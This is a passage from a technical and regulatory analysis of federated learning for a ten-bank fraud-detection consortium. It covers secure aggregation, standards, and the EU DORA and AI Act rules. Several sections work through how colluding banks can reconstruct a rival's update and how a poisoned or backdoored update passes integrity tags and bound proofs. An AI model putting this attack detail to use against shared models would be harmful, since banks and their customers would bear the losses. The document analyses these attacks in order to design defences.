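Some methods allow limited checks without revealing any single bank's update. *SAFELearning* (2021) reveals the totals of subgroups so that the server can look for anomalies. If the ten banks form two groups of five, an unusual total narrows the search to five banks. Smaller groups would narrow it further but hide each bank less well. *BaFFLe* (2020) checks only the combined model, which works with secure aggregation. The banks could then reject a bad round, but they wouldn't know who caused it, and a backdoor could still go undetected.

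### What colluding banks can learn

The banks can calculate the sum of the updates from the change in the shared model. In the three-bank example, A and B can subtract their 4 and 7 from 9 to get C's −2. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because A and B need only the sum and their own updates.

With all ten banks taking part, nine would have to collude to calculate the last one's update exactly. If three banks drop out, six are enough. Eight colluding banks could also learn a lot about the other two. If those were a large bank with 25 million records and a small one with 4 million, the large bank would have 86% of their combined weight, so what remained after the eight subtracted their own updates would mostly reflect the large bank's update.

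The sum can also reveal individual payments. If each bank takes a single training step, the sum of their updates has the same form as an update from one bank holding all the records. In principle, the attack by Diana and colleagues, which isolates a payment by comparing neighbouring neurons, could therefore work on the sum, though it would not show which bank the payment came from.

### DSFL, a version designed for banks

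In April 2026, Panth and Nigam proposed Dynamic Sharded Federated Learning (DSFL) in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*. In each round, DSFL randomly divides the banks into small groups, called shards, and only banks in the same shard share masks. With shards of 20, a network of 1,000 banks has 9,500 pairs of banks sharing masks instead of 499,500. For ten banks in shards of five, the reduction from 45 pairs to 20 hardly matters.

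Sharding weakens privacy, however. The masks cancel within each shard, so the coordinator can calculate each shard's total. If four of a shard's five members collude with the coordinator, they can expose the fifth member's update. Panth and Nigam recommend shards of 20, where 19 members would have to collude, but the consortium has only ten banks.

Their formula also assigns each bank to a shard independently, so the shards can differ in size. With ten banks and two shards, there is about a 2% chance in each round that one bank ends up alone. That bank would have no other bank to share masks with, and the coordinator would see its update. An implementation would need to prevent this.

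The "verifiable" part is an integrity tag. The coordinator publishes a list of random numbers, one per parameter. Each bank multiplies each entry of its masked message by the matching number and adds up the results to get its tag. The coordinator does the same calculation on the sum of the messages and checks that the result equals the sum of the tags.

With one parameter and a random number of 3, the honest messages have tags of 18, 30 and −21, which add up to 27, or 3 × 9. After B poisons its update, the tags are 18, −111 and −21, which add up to −114, or 3 × −38, so the poisoned update passes too. The check can catch a message that someone has altered without changing its tag, but a dishonest bank can calculate the correct tag for its poisoned message. Panth and Nigam acknowledge that the tags don't catch updates that are "semantically harmful but arithmetically consistent".

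One proposal is to add robust aggregation later, applied to the decrypted total. But a robust rule has to compare several values, and the total is only one. Even two shard totals would be too few, because the median of two values is the same as their average.

### What the DSFL experiment tested

Panth and Nigam used a public dataset of 284,807 real card transactions from September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They divided the data among ten simulated banks on one machine and gave each bank a different mix of payment amounts. The shared model caught 91.2% of the frauds in the test data, compared with an average of 68% for models the banks trained alone.

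This result is encouraging, and the transactions are real, unlike those in the experiments by J.P. Morgan and Swift. But the test data contained only about 98 frauds, so the gain is about 23 more frauds caught. Panth and Nigam also don't report the corresponding false alarm rate. The gain comes from training together, not from DSFL's cryptography, because the masks cancel and leave an ordinary sum.

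In the dropout test, 20% of the banks disconnected during a round. DSFL removed the leftover masks in under 0.8 seconds, and the model's performance did not differ significantly from its performance without dropouts. However, the test had only five runs, which could be too few to detect a modest drop in performance.

Panth and Nigam's chart shows Google's 2017 protocol failing under the same conditions, but that protocol was built to recover from dropouts. DSFL's recovery method is weaker. When a bank drops out, the remaining banks reveal the secrets they share with it. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this method but replaced it because another participant might drop out before answering. DSFL also has no second mask, so a bank's update could be exposed if it arrives after the other banks have revealed those secrets.

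Panth and Nigam extrapolated their speed comparison from runs with ten simulated banks, assuming an ideal network. For 1,000 participants, they estimate 12.4 seconds for DSFL, 85.2 for the 2017 protocol and 420.5 for Paillier, an older encryption method. The 2017 protocol is also a dated comparison. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) had already described a protocol in which each participant's computation and communication grow much more slowly with the size of the group, and Flower's SecAgg+ is based on that work.

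Panth and Nigam count banks that plant backdoors among possible attackers, but the only attack they tested was a malformed update in round 10. DSFL rejected it, while an unprotected model never recovered. They did not test backdoors, false labels, poisoned updates with correct tags, colluding banks or attempts to reconstruct payments. The experiment shows that DSFL can reject one kind of malformed update, but provides little evidence that it can stop poisoning by a competent attacker.

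### Proving that a hidden update stays within bounds

A bank can prove that its update meets a condition without revealing the update. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each participant first sends a commitment to every number in its update, which hides the number but prevents the sender from changing it later. The participant then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers are within an agreed limit, which reveals nothing else about them. The limit can apply to each parameter or to the length (norm) of the whole update.

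If the limit is 10 per parameter, B can't produce a valid proof for −40, and the coordinator knows that B's proof failed. But B can still send −10 in every round.

For 8,192 parameters, creating the proof took 5.5 seconds and checking it took 0.57 seconds. A small fraud model might take less time, since one with 30 inputs and layers of 64 and 32 neurons has about 4,100 parameters. Larger models take longer, and *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,742 seconds, or 79 minutes, for RoFL with 818,000 parameters.

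*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a newer system, developed with another researcher at J.P. Morgan, that can complete a round even when some participants cheat. Each participant needs roughly 15 seconds for its proofs when the model has about 16,000 parameters. But the tested version relies on a committee of 512 participants to help with decryption, so a ten-bank consortium couldn't use it without changes.

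These limits work well against an attacker who tries to take over the model in a single round, but less well against one who takes part in every round, as a member bank would. Lycklama and colleagues tested one such attacker among the 30 or 40 participants in each round. The backdoor worked less than 10% of the time when it targeted a common type of image, but with a rare type its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 on photographs.

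Adding an artificial pattern to common images also made the attack much more successful. A payment ending in 37 cents and made at 3:05 a.m. is the same kind of trigger. Lycklama and colleagues consider such a persistent attacker unlikely, but they are thinking of phones chosen at random.

A proof could cover more than an update's size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs that a participant ran a training step correctly, but correct training on false fraud labels still produces a poisoned update. *NOMAI* (2026), which uses committees to check hidden updates, makes this limitation explicit by defining a valid update as one that passes the chosen test.

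### Comparing updates under encryption

Robust rules have to compare the updates with each other, which takes a lot of computation when the updates are hidden. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* explains that even the steps of a sorting procedure can reveal something about the numbers being sorted, so the computer has to follow the same steps whatever the data. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation protocols.

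Other designs keep updates private and still check for poisoned ones, but they require the banks to trust another party. *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The server works out the encrypted distances between updates. A trusted key centre decrypts and ranks the distances, then tells the server in encrypted form which updates to use.

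With ten participants and about 62,000 parameters, Krum took 1.17 seconds without encryption, 58.4 with a standard encryption library and 3.65 with Lancelot. With 1.2 million parameters, Lancelot took 287 seconds, compared with about 17 without encryption. This seems fast enough for banks that train overnight. But the key centre could read every update if it got hold of the encrypted copies.

Kasyap and colleagues instead divide the work between at least two servers and assume that one is honest. Their system can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. With ten participants and 100,000 parameters, Krum required about 110 megabytes of communication and the trimmed mean required 61.

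To sort the updates for the trimmed mean, the servers multiply the differences between updates by one secret factor and decrypt the results. If the factor is 5, they might see that bank A's update minus B's is −15 and A's minus C's is 30, which is enough to sort the three. But if A and B tell a server that their true updates are 4 and 7, it can work out the factor and calculate C's update as 4 − 30/5 = −2. Based on the published steps, two colluding banks and one server could apparently recover each of the other eight updates in a group of ten. With ordinary secure aggregation, they would learn only the sum of those eight.

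Encryption doesn't fix the weaknesses of robust aggregation rules, so a poisoned update close to the honest ones can still pass. Kasyap and colleagues report that accuracy fell little when 40% of participants were malicious, even under a backdoor attack, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether a backdoor worked.

### Protected hardware, and who may find out

A server with a trusted execution environment can combine the banks' updates without calculating with encrypted numbers. The banks encrypt their updates so that only the software inside that environment can read them. The software combines the updates using Krum or another rule and releases the resulting model. The banks can use remote attestation to check the code, but not to check whether an update has been poisoned.

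*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lists a system of this kind, SEAR, but doesn't give its running time. Jiang and colleagues report 1.17 seconds for unencrypted Krum, which suggests that the rule itself needn't be slow, but that figure doesn't include the time the protection would add. The banks would also have to accept the risk of physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

Swift's 2024 plan included both a protected server and secure aggregation. If secure aggregation's masks hide each update even from the software on the protected server, that software can't inspect the updates for poisoning any more than an ordinary server could.

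The methods also differ in whom the banks have to trust and whether anyone can identify the sender of a bad update:

| Method | Whom the banks have to trust | Who can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Enough other banks not to collude | Nobody |
| Proofs of bounds | The same banks, and the coordinator to check the proofs | A bank whose proof fails |
| Robust rules under encryption | A key centre or at least one server | Banks whose updates the rule excludes |
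| Protected hardware | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | Whoever the agreed code is allowed to name |

The consortium could also agree in advance on when individual updates may be revealed. Each bank could store an encrypted copy of every update it sends, with the decryption key split so that any seven banks together could open the archive after an incident. Each bank would need to prove that the stored copy matched the update it had sent, perhaps with commitments like those in RoFL. Investigators could then trace a backdoor to its sender, and the archive would contain the individual updates that FedRecover and FAUN need. But seven banks could also open it to study a competitor, so the contract would have to define what counts as an incident and who may see the results.

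## Standards written for federated learning by IEEE, ISO and China

The ten banks would have less to negotiate in their contract if they could adopt a published standard. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has published at least four documents on federated learning, and China has national, industry and association standards for it, some of them for finance. The most detailed standards cover identity, encrypted connections and logs well, but they do little about a genuine member bank that sends a poisoned update.

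### IEEE guides and ISO's broader standards

IEEE uses "standard" for documents with mandatory requirements. Its recommended practices set out the procedures it prefers, and its guides describe possible approaches without clearly recommending one. The four IEEE documents on federated learning are one recommended practice and three guides. All are voluntary, and if the consortium required members to follow one of the guides, it would find it hard to prove that a bank had not done so.

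The oldest of these standards is IEEE's guide 3652.1, approved in September 2020 and published the following March (IEEE, 2021). *An Introduction to the Federated Learning Standard* (Zhang and Mao, 2021) describes the guide's four roles. Data owners train on their own records, a coordinator combines the results, model users pay to use the model, and auditors check that the training was correct and followed the rules. The consortium has no auditor, so the role is a useful suggestion, although with secure aggregation the auditor might see only the sum of the updates.

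According to Zhang and Mao, the guide also measures tampering by how much data the attacker altered and how far the model's performance fell as a result. These measures work for general sabotage but would barely register a backdoor. If the model scores a million payments and lets through all 50 that carry a gang's trigger, its accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points. An intruder who writes the update directly may also have altered no training records.

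The guide's requirements depend on the application. A health system must withstand three defined types of attack (security level 4) and prevent malicious participants from inferring private data (privacy level 2). Such levels could be useful in a contract between banks if the banks also agreed on how to test them.

The recommended practice, number 2986, is closer to what the consortium needs. IEEE (2024) lists its contents as malicious and accidental failures, requirements for the system and its participants, methods of defence and recovery, and the evaluation of risks. The scope stated in IEEE (2024) is narrower than this list, with "defense mechanisms against non-malicious failures" but only "examples of adversarial attacks". A bank losing its connection during a round is a non-malicious failure, and the remedies for that don't stop an intruder. The 57-page text costs about €77.

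IEEE authorised work on 2986 in March 2021 and approved the text in December 2023. XFED, the attack that defeated several newer defences, appeared in 2026, so the text can't cover it. IEEE lists no active project for the working group, and a standard can remain active for ten years without a revision. A consortium that adopted 2986 would therefore need its own list of attacks to test against, and would have to update it much more often than every ten years.

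In December 2024, IEEE (2024) published IEEE 3187, a guide to "trustworthy" federated learning. It deals with the balance between privacy, security, performance and efficiency, with supervision throughout a system's life, and with explaining the model's results. In Nayak's experiment, privacy noise removed most of the benefit of the trimmed mean, which shows why that balance matters. Because IEEE 3187 is a guide, banks still have to choose the numerical settings themselves.

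In April 2025, IEEE published number 3127, a 40-page guide to federated learning with a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly rewrite. The guide presents the blockchain as a way to make training easier to audit and trace (IEEE, 2025). This could suit ten competing banks that don't want the coordinator to keep the only log. If bank A sent a poisoned update, the blockchain would preserve good evidence of it, but the update would still be in the model.

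ISO's relevant work, published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is broader. ISO/IEC 4922 covers secure multiparty computation, a family of techniques for calculating a joint result from inputs that stay secret. Part 1 (2023) gives general definitions, and Part 2 (2024) covers methods that split a secret into shares. ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy in AI, were drafts in 2025. Both give guidance for AI systems in general, so they probably won't set pass marks for a federated model.

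### A Chinese national standard without a security chapter

The code of a Chinese standard shows who issued it. GB marks a national standard, JR a financial one and YD a telecommunications one. A "/T" after any of these means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. Codes that begin with T mark standards issued by associations, which are also voluntary.

China's national standard for federated learning is GB/T 46284-2025, *Artificial intelligence: Technical specifications of federated learning* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on October 5, 2025, the day it was published. Its drafters included the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the Bank of Communications and WeBank, an online bank that developed some of the earliest federated learning software for finance.

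The standard sets out the architecture, participants and workflow of a federated system, and is meant to help buyers compare products. It has chapters on functional requirements, performance requirements and the tests for each, but none on security. Rules on identity or logging may appear in the functional chapter, which has a part on management. The performance requirements include data quality and incentives for participants. Incentives can affect security, because a bank that earns more for contributing more records has another reason to overstate how many it contributed.

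The standard's definition of federated learning requires the original data to stay within a "trusted domain" that the data provider defines. Systems still exchange gradients or parameters, so a system could meet the definition even if the coordinator could reconstruct payments from the updates it received.

A telecommunications standard, *Privacy computing federated learning product performance requirements and testing methods* (2024), also concentrates on performance. China's financial regulators do not appear to have issued a standard for federated learning itself. The closest document is the *White Paper on the Application of Federated Learning Technology in Finance* (March 2022), which defines the roles and terms. It was published by the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance, whose members include banks and technology companies.

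### Tests for secure multiparty computation in finance

China's central bank issued a financial standard for secure multiparty computation, JR/T 0196-2020. In secure aggregation, a simple case of this technique, the parties jointly compute a sum. In June 2021 the Payment & Clearing Association of China produced a test manual, *Testing specification on secure multi-party computation financial application* (2021), based on the standard.

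The manual marks each test as mandatory, optional or conditional on what the supplier claims. Using the manual is voluntary, so "mandatory" means necessary for a pass. To test identity, the tester reads the design documents, starts a calculation, captures the messages between participants and checks that both sides authenticate each other. The tester also tries to get around the access rights. Some requirements have exact values. For example, breaking the protocol has to take an attacker at least $2^{112}$ steps. An exact value is more useful in a contract than GovTech's advice to define a setting, which doesn't recommend a value.

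Much of the privacy testing consists of capturing traffic and searching it for private data. That suits multiparty computation, where messages should look random, but it would be misleading for ordinary federated learning. A tester would see no payment in the weight changes a bank sends, but dividing those changes by the bias change can recover a payment.

The manual also uses the definition of a leak in JR/T 0196-2020, which excludes anything a participant can work out from the result. In shared training the result is the model, and a model can reveal whether a payment was in its training data. A product could pass every mandatory test and still produce a fraud model that reveals this.

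The manual has separate tests for "semi-honest" participants, who follow the rules but study what they receive, and for malicious ones. One condition for passing the semi-honest test is that all participants are semi-honest. The tester checks this using documents, configuration files and an interview with the technical lead, but can't tell from these how bank A's machine will behave after an intruder takes it over.

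If the supplier claims protection against malicious participants, the product must include a way to simulate one. The simulated participant replaces correct intermediate values with random numbers, and the system passes if it detects this, stops and returns no result. This is a proper attack test, but it checks only that the calculation was correct, not that the inputs were honest. If bank B in the three-bank example enters its poisoned −40 at the start and follows every later step, the system correctly returns the poisoned sum. Cryptographic protection against malicious participants normally has this limit, because a protocol can't determine what B's input should have been.

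Stopping also has a drawback, because a bank that corrupted every round could prevent the other nine from finishing unless they could identify and exclude it. The manual requires records for tracing a participant that breaks the agreement. Participants must keep logs for at least six months and protect the evidence with techniques such as digital signatures. If an intruder planted a backdoor in January and nobody noticed until August, a bank that kept logs only for the minimum period might already have deleted the relevant one.

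The machines that do the calculation must also delete their cached intermediate values. This protects customers, but it could remove material investigators would need to reconstruct one bank's update for a repair with FedRecover or FAUN.

In one of the optional tests, the tester runs a deliberately unsafe algorithm and checks whether the system recognises it. This test should probably be mandatory for shared training, and the rigged model from the attack by Diana and colleagues would be a good test case.

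### Connecting platforms from different suppliers

Banks that use different suppliers' software can train models together only if the products can exchange messages and agree on each step. To address this, the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance published T/BFIA 031-2024, *Technical specification for privacy computing interconnection platform in the financial industry* (2024), in March 2024. It covers federated learning, multiparty computation and trusted execution environments. More than 50 organisations helped to draft it, including UnionPay, large state banks, Ant Group, Tencent and Huawei.

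According to the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance's *Measures for the Management of Group Standards*, members and others adopt the alliance's standards voluntarily. The rules also call for these standards to be stricter than national standards and at least as strict as industry standards.

Suppose bank A uses one supplier's platform and bank B another's. Under the specification, a joint calculation goes roughly like this:

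1. The platforms authenticate each other with digital certificates, and the banks set up a cooperation with an expiry date.
2. Each bank authorises the use of its data. It can limit the period and purpose, and can withdraw permission later.
3. One bank creates a job in a common format, which lists the steps, their order, the participants and the settings.
4. Each platform loads the algorithm as a container, a package with everything the software needs to run.
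5. The platforms exchange messages with a common header, which includes the sender, the receiver, an access token and a tracing number, until the job succeeds or fails.

The specification would save the consortium a lot of work. The expiry date and the right to withdraw data help when a bank leaves, and digital signatures make it hard for a bank to deny sending a message. The specification also sets a common format for attestation reports, so one bank's software can check evidence from another bank's type of processor. But whoever checks a report may choose which properties to check, so two banks can both conform while one checks much less than the other.

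| Subject | Payment & Clearing Association of China, 2021 | Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant identity | Both sides authenticate each other by cryptographic means | Both sides authenticate each other with digital certificates |
| Protection of what participants send | Encrypted channels; no private data in captured traffic | Encryption and signatures; intermediate parameters stay "invisible" |
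| Poisoning | Corrupted intermediate values only, and only if the supplier claims protection | No clause |
| Logging | Tamper-resistant records, with logs kept for at least six months | Records of data, projects, jobs and models throughout their life; tracing the calculation itself is only recommended |
| Conformity testing | Separate tests with conditions for passing each | Checks against expected results, with a verdict of conforming or not |

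The specification requires intermediate parameters to stay "invisible". Updates are intermediate parameters, so a strict reading would push the consortium towards secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, including poisoned ones. The specification doesn't address this consequence.

Other clauses set a goal but no test for it. For example, a new algorithm must not introduce new security risks to the existing platform, but the chapter on verification has no procedure for checking this. The chapter does include one real security test, in which the tester tries to tamper with credentials and access tokens. The tester also runs the secure calculations and confirms that the results are correct. The chapter does not require anyone to try to reconstruct a customer's record or plant a backdoor.

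The specification requires platforms to support a security check before an algorithm runs. It only recommends that they scan another supplier's package for vulnerabilities, check its signature, compare its hash, and check that the model a bank is about to use is the one the earlier job produced. The consortium could make the recommended checks compulsory by changing "should" to "must" in its own contract.

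### Why compatible systems can still be unsafe

Two systems are interoperable if each can correctly read and act on the other's messages. A poisoned update can have a valid certificate, the right header and the right number of parameters, so an interoperable platform will add it to the model, as it should with a legitimate one.

Platforms can also agree on an unsuitable setting. An appendix to the alliance's specification gives example settings for private set intersection, which lets two parties find the records they have in common without revealing the rest. Each party encrypts the other's encrypted records a second time, so that matching records produce the same value. The platforms can shorten these values to reduce traffic, and the example keeps at most 30 bits. At 30 bits, two different records have the same shortened value with a probability of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion.

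The appendix uses 10,000 as its example of the number of records. If each side has that many, there are 100 million pairs to compare, and the expected number of false matches is about 0.1. But if two banks compared 4 million records each, the expected number would be

$$\frac{(4 \times 10^{6})^2}{2^{30}} \approx 15{,}000 .$$

Both platforms would report success, and a fraud model could then learn from thousands of pairs that wrongly matched one customer's payment with another customer's account. The 30 bits are only an example, and the parties can turn the shortening off, but two platforms that copied the example would still be compatible with each other.

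Connecting different systems can also create new places to attack. If one platform splits its secrets into shares and another uses homomorphic encryption, something has to convert between the two. The specification allows a separate intermediary to do this, and its sample message has an optional field for "a key or other security parameter". If the banks put a decryption key there, whoever ran the intermediary might be able to read the data. A consortium would need to keep such keys out of the message or treat the intermediary's operator as a possible attacker.

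On the other hand, interoperability can make a consortium safer by letting its members use different software. If five of the ten banks ran FLARE and the other five ran another package, an attacker would need a flaw in each to take over all ten. The coordinator would have to process messages from both packages, so it might need more protection.

### What certification can and can't establish

China's national testing and certification centres helped write both the payment association's manual and the alliance's specification, and could certify products against them. Companies that sell such products also helped write both documents. Their knowledge makes the tests more practical, but they had a reason to prefer tests that their own products would pass.

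IEEE is less directly involved in certification. *Federated Machine Learning*, an IEEE white paper by members of the group that wrote guide 3652.1, offers an overview of the technology as a possible basis for certifications and product ratings, but it does not set a test that a product can pass or fail.

Neither of the two Chinese documents contains test results, such as how many products failed or what the suppliers then changed, so they provide no evidence that certification has made banks' systems harder to attack. Published failure rates would help, but it would be better to have the same red team attack both certified and uncertified products, much as independent teams attacked the entries in the prize challenge.

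A certificate also covers only the version and settings that the tester examined. FLARE could have passed an identity test despite the 2026 flaw in its message format. It could also pass a test in which each bank generates its own key, then go into service with an administrator generating all ten keys. The consortium would have to repeat the tests on its own installation, and again after each major upgrade.

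## European Union rules applied to a consortium of banks

The ten banks can choose which of these standards to adopt, but if they hold European Union licences, they must follow EU law. The two most important laws are the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the AI Act. DORA, adopted in 2022, governs the security of financial firms' computer systems and has applied since January 2025. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems according to the harm they could do. DORA applies whether the banks train a fraud model or a credit model, but the AI Act's rules on poisoning apply only to the credit model, and not before December 2027.

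### Keys, access and new versions of the model

DORA binds each bank separately. The firms it covers, listed in Article 2, include banks and their technology suppliers but not consortia as such.

Under Article 9(4), a bank must allow only the system access that approved tasks need, use strong authentication "based on relevant standards" and protect its cryptographic keys. A client certificate whose private key never leaves bank A's hardware module would fit these requirements well. FLARE's older enrolment method, in which an administrator creates every bank's private key, would be hard to defend to a supervisor, although the article doesn't rule it out. The article also doesn't name a protocol or set a maximum life for certificates. Article 15 leaves the details of cryptography and access rights to further rules.

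A bank must also record, test, approve and verify every change to its software. A new version of the shared model is presumably such a change, so bank B must take these steps before it lets the coordinator replace the model that scores its live payments. This is DORA's closest requirement to a check for poisoning, but the article doesn't specify the test, and an ordinary accuracy test would miss a backdoor.

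The same article requires network connections that a bank can cut instantly, to stop problems from spreading between "interconnected financial processes". If bank B cuts its connection to the coordinator, it won't receive the next poisoned model, but the poisoned model it already has will keep scoring payments. Bank B therefore also needs a clean earlier version and a way to switch to it.

### Is a coordinator that the banks own still a supplier?

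DORA has detailed rules for "ICT (information and communication technology) third-party service providers". Article 3(19) defines such a provider as any undertaking that provides ICT services. Article 3(21) defines those services as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis, and recital 35, part of the law's explanatory introduction, calls for a broad reading. Running a server that regularly combines the banks' updates easily fits this definition. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so a coordinator that the ten banks own jointly is also a provider.

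A company owned in equal shares by ten competing banks probably isn't an "intra-group" supplier, which Article 3(20) defines as part of a financial group and working mainly for that group. Shared ownership of the company doesn't make the banks a group. The answer could differ for savings banks or cooperative banks that belong to one institutional protection scheme. Recital 31 puts intra-group suppliers under the same rules as other suppliers, so the classification matters less than it might seem.

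One of the two large banks could run the coordinator instead. Under Recital 63, a bank that provides ICT services to other banks counts as a supplier, but Article 31(8) exempts it from DORA's direct European oversight of "critical" suppliers because supervisors already oversee it as a bank. Companies that process payments also count as suppliers under Recital 63. One bank questioned that reading in the European Banking Authority's *Q&A 2024_7290* (2026), so a consortium that wants a payment network as its coordinator should confirm the network's status first.

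DORA's rules on suppliers don't seem to cover the relationship between member banks, through which poisoned updates are most likely to spread. Bank A deals only with the coordinator and has no contract to provide bank B with anything. But it regularly sends updates that end up in the model bank B uses, and one could call that a data service. Each of the ten banks would then supply the other nine, making 90 supplier relationships, and bank B would have a right to inspect bank A.

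### What the contract with the coordinator must contain

Article 28 leaves each bank fully responsible for meeting its own obligations, whatever it buys from a supplier. Before signing a contract, the bank has to examine the coordinator's suitability, possible conflicts of interest and the risk of depending on a supplier it can't easily replace.

Every contract must state where the coordinator processes and stores data, how it protects them, and how it will help after an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance (Article 30(2)). The banks should apply the data protection clause to the updates as well as to any customer records. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a paper from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous.

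Article 30(3) adds requirements if the service supports a "critical or important function". Under Article 3(22) this includes any function whose failure would materially impair the bank's services or its compliance with the law. Screening live payments for fraud probably qualifies. If it does, the contract must set precise performance targets, require the coordinator to take part in the bank's security tests, and require it to keep providing the service for a transition period if the bank leaves.

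The contract must also give the bank an unrestricted right to inspect the coordinator. In a consortium this right creates a security problem, because an inspector from bank A could see the other nine banks' updates and perhaps reconstruct their customers' payments. The article allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights, as it could here. An independent auditor who works for all ten banks would be the obvious choice.

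### When a poisoned model is a reportable incident

Suppose an intruder at bank A plants a backdoor in the shared model, and all ten banks let a gang's payments through for three months without any system going down. Would the banks have to report the incident?

Article 3(8) of DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a bank's systems and harms the bank's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. An event can meet this definition without causing an outage. Bank A plainly had such an incident, since someone broke into its training machine and manipulated its update.

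It is less obvious for the other nine banks. Bank B installed the model itself and its computers worked as intended, so a lawyer could argue that nobody compromised their security. The better reading is probably that the model's parameters are data and the intruder damaged their integrity. Bank B doesn't have to settle this question for a fraud model, because Article 23 also applies the reporting rules to payment-related incidents. Article 3(9) defines these to include unplanned harm to payment services "whether ICT-related or not". This second category may not cover a poisoned credit model.

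Banks must record every ICT-related incident but report only major ones. Article 18 lists the criteria: the clients and transactions affected, the duration and any downtime, the geographical spread, the loss of data (including loss of integrity), the importance of the service, and the cost. The supervisory authorities' more detailed rules add thresholds. General sabotage that left the fraud model unable to detect fraud for a week would very likely count as major. A backdoor might not, because each bank would apparently assess only its own loss. If the gang took €60,000 at each of the ten banks, €600,000 in total, all ten could decide that the incident was too small to report.

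A bank that does report an incident sends an initial notification, an intermediate report, and a final report once it has found the root cause. Bank B would struggle to complete the final report, because the evidence of the cause is in bank A's logs. If the banks use secure aggregation, the coordinator couldn't tell bank B which bank to ask.

DORA also gives bank A no firm duty to warn the other banks. Bank A's incident plans must provide for informing other financial firms "as appropriate" (Article 17(3)), and the authorities share reports with each other, including across borders. The coordinator has a clearer duty because its contract must require it to notify each bank of anything that could materially affect the service, but it can report only what it knows. The consortium's agreement should therefore require any member that suspects an intrusion on its training machine to tell the others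 within hours, however small its own loss.

### Penetration tests and warnings

Article 24 requires a bank to test, at least once a year, all systems that support critical or important functions. Article 25 gives examples of suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews and attack scenarios. A bank could easily include an attempt to plant a backdoor, but is not required to.

Supervisors also select some banks, mainly large or systemically important ones, for threat-led penetration testing. At least once every three years, a red team must attack the bank's live systems the way real attackers would (Article 26). The two largest members of the consortium might have to be tested, and the five small ones probably wouldn't, although an intruder could reach the shared model through any of them.

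One joint test of the whole consortium would make sense, but DORA restricts joint testing. Article 26(4) allows "pooled" testing, in which several banks test a common supplier under the direction of one of them, only where including the supplier in a bank's own test could be expected to harm the service to customers outside DORA's scope or the confidentiality of their data. The legislators seem to have had large cloud companies in mind. A coordinator whose only customers are ten EU banks has no customers outside DORA's scope, so on a literal reading its banks can't use pooled testing. They could still run a joint test voluntarily, though it might not count towards their duty to test every three years.

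A backdoor planted in the live model would expose the customers of all ten banks, so testing would require care. The red team could break into bank A's real training machine, then send the manipulated update to a copy of the coordinator.

DORA also encourages banks to exchange information about cyber threats. Recitals 32 to 34 explain that firms had been reluctant to share it because they were unsure about data protection, competition and liability law, and promote voluntary sharing among trusted parties within the limits of those laws. This gives bank A some support for telling the other members how an intruder got in and what trigger the backdoor used. It supports training a fraud model together much less, because the model updates reflect what banks have learned from customers' payments, which mostly isn't information about cyber threats.

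### The AI Act separates credit from fraud

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(b) includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, but excepts systems used to detect financial fraud.

Suppose the consortium trains two models, one that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan and one that scores payments for fraud. The credit model is high-risk unless it scores only companies. The fraud model isn't high-risk under this point. If a bank started using the fraud score to decide who gets a loan, the exception would probably no longer apply.

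Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or "pre-trained components used in training" ("model poisoning").

This wording fits federated learning imperfectly. An employee who changes fraud or default labels at bank A commits data poisoning. An intruder who directly writes the model update doesn't manipulate any training data, and it is debatable whether an update is a pre-trained component. (A starting model like the one Swift planned to supply clearly is.) The list isn't exhaustive, so the general duty to withstand attacks should still cover an intruder's manipulated update. The duty is harder to apply to a dishonest member such as bank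 A, which is an authorised participant and perhaps not a third party.

The provider is mainly responsible for making a high-risk system comply with Article 15. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the coordinator supplies the credit model under its own brand, it is the provider, and the banks are "deployers" with lighter duties. If each bank puts the model into service under its own name, there may be ten providers, each responsible for a model that the other nine helped to train.

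| | Shared credit model | Shared fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Applies now | Applies now |
| High-risk under the AI Act | Yes, if it scores individuals | No |
| Legal duty to address poisoning by name | From December 2, 2027 | None |
| Standard planned to support that duty | Draft prEN 18282 | The same draft, voluntarily |

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them days before. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect on July 27, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated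 products.

Systems in service before the high-risk rules apply have a grace period until their design changes significantly. Banks could disagree about whether a year of further training rounds counts as such a change.

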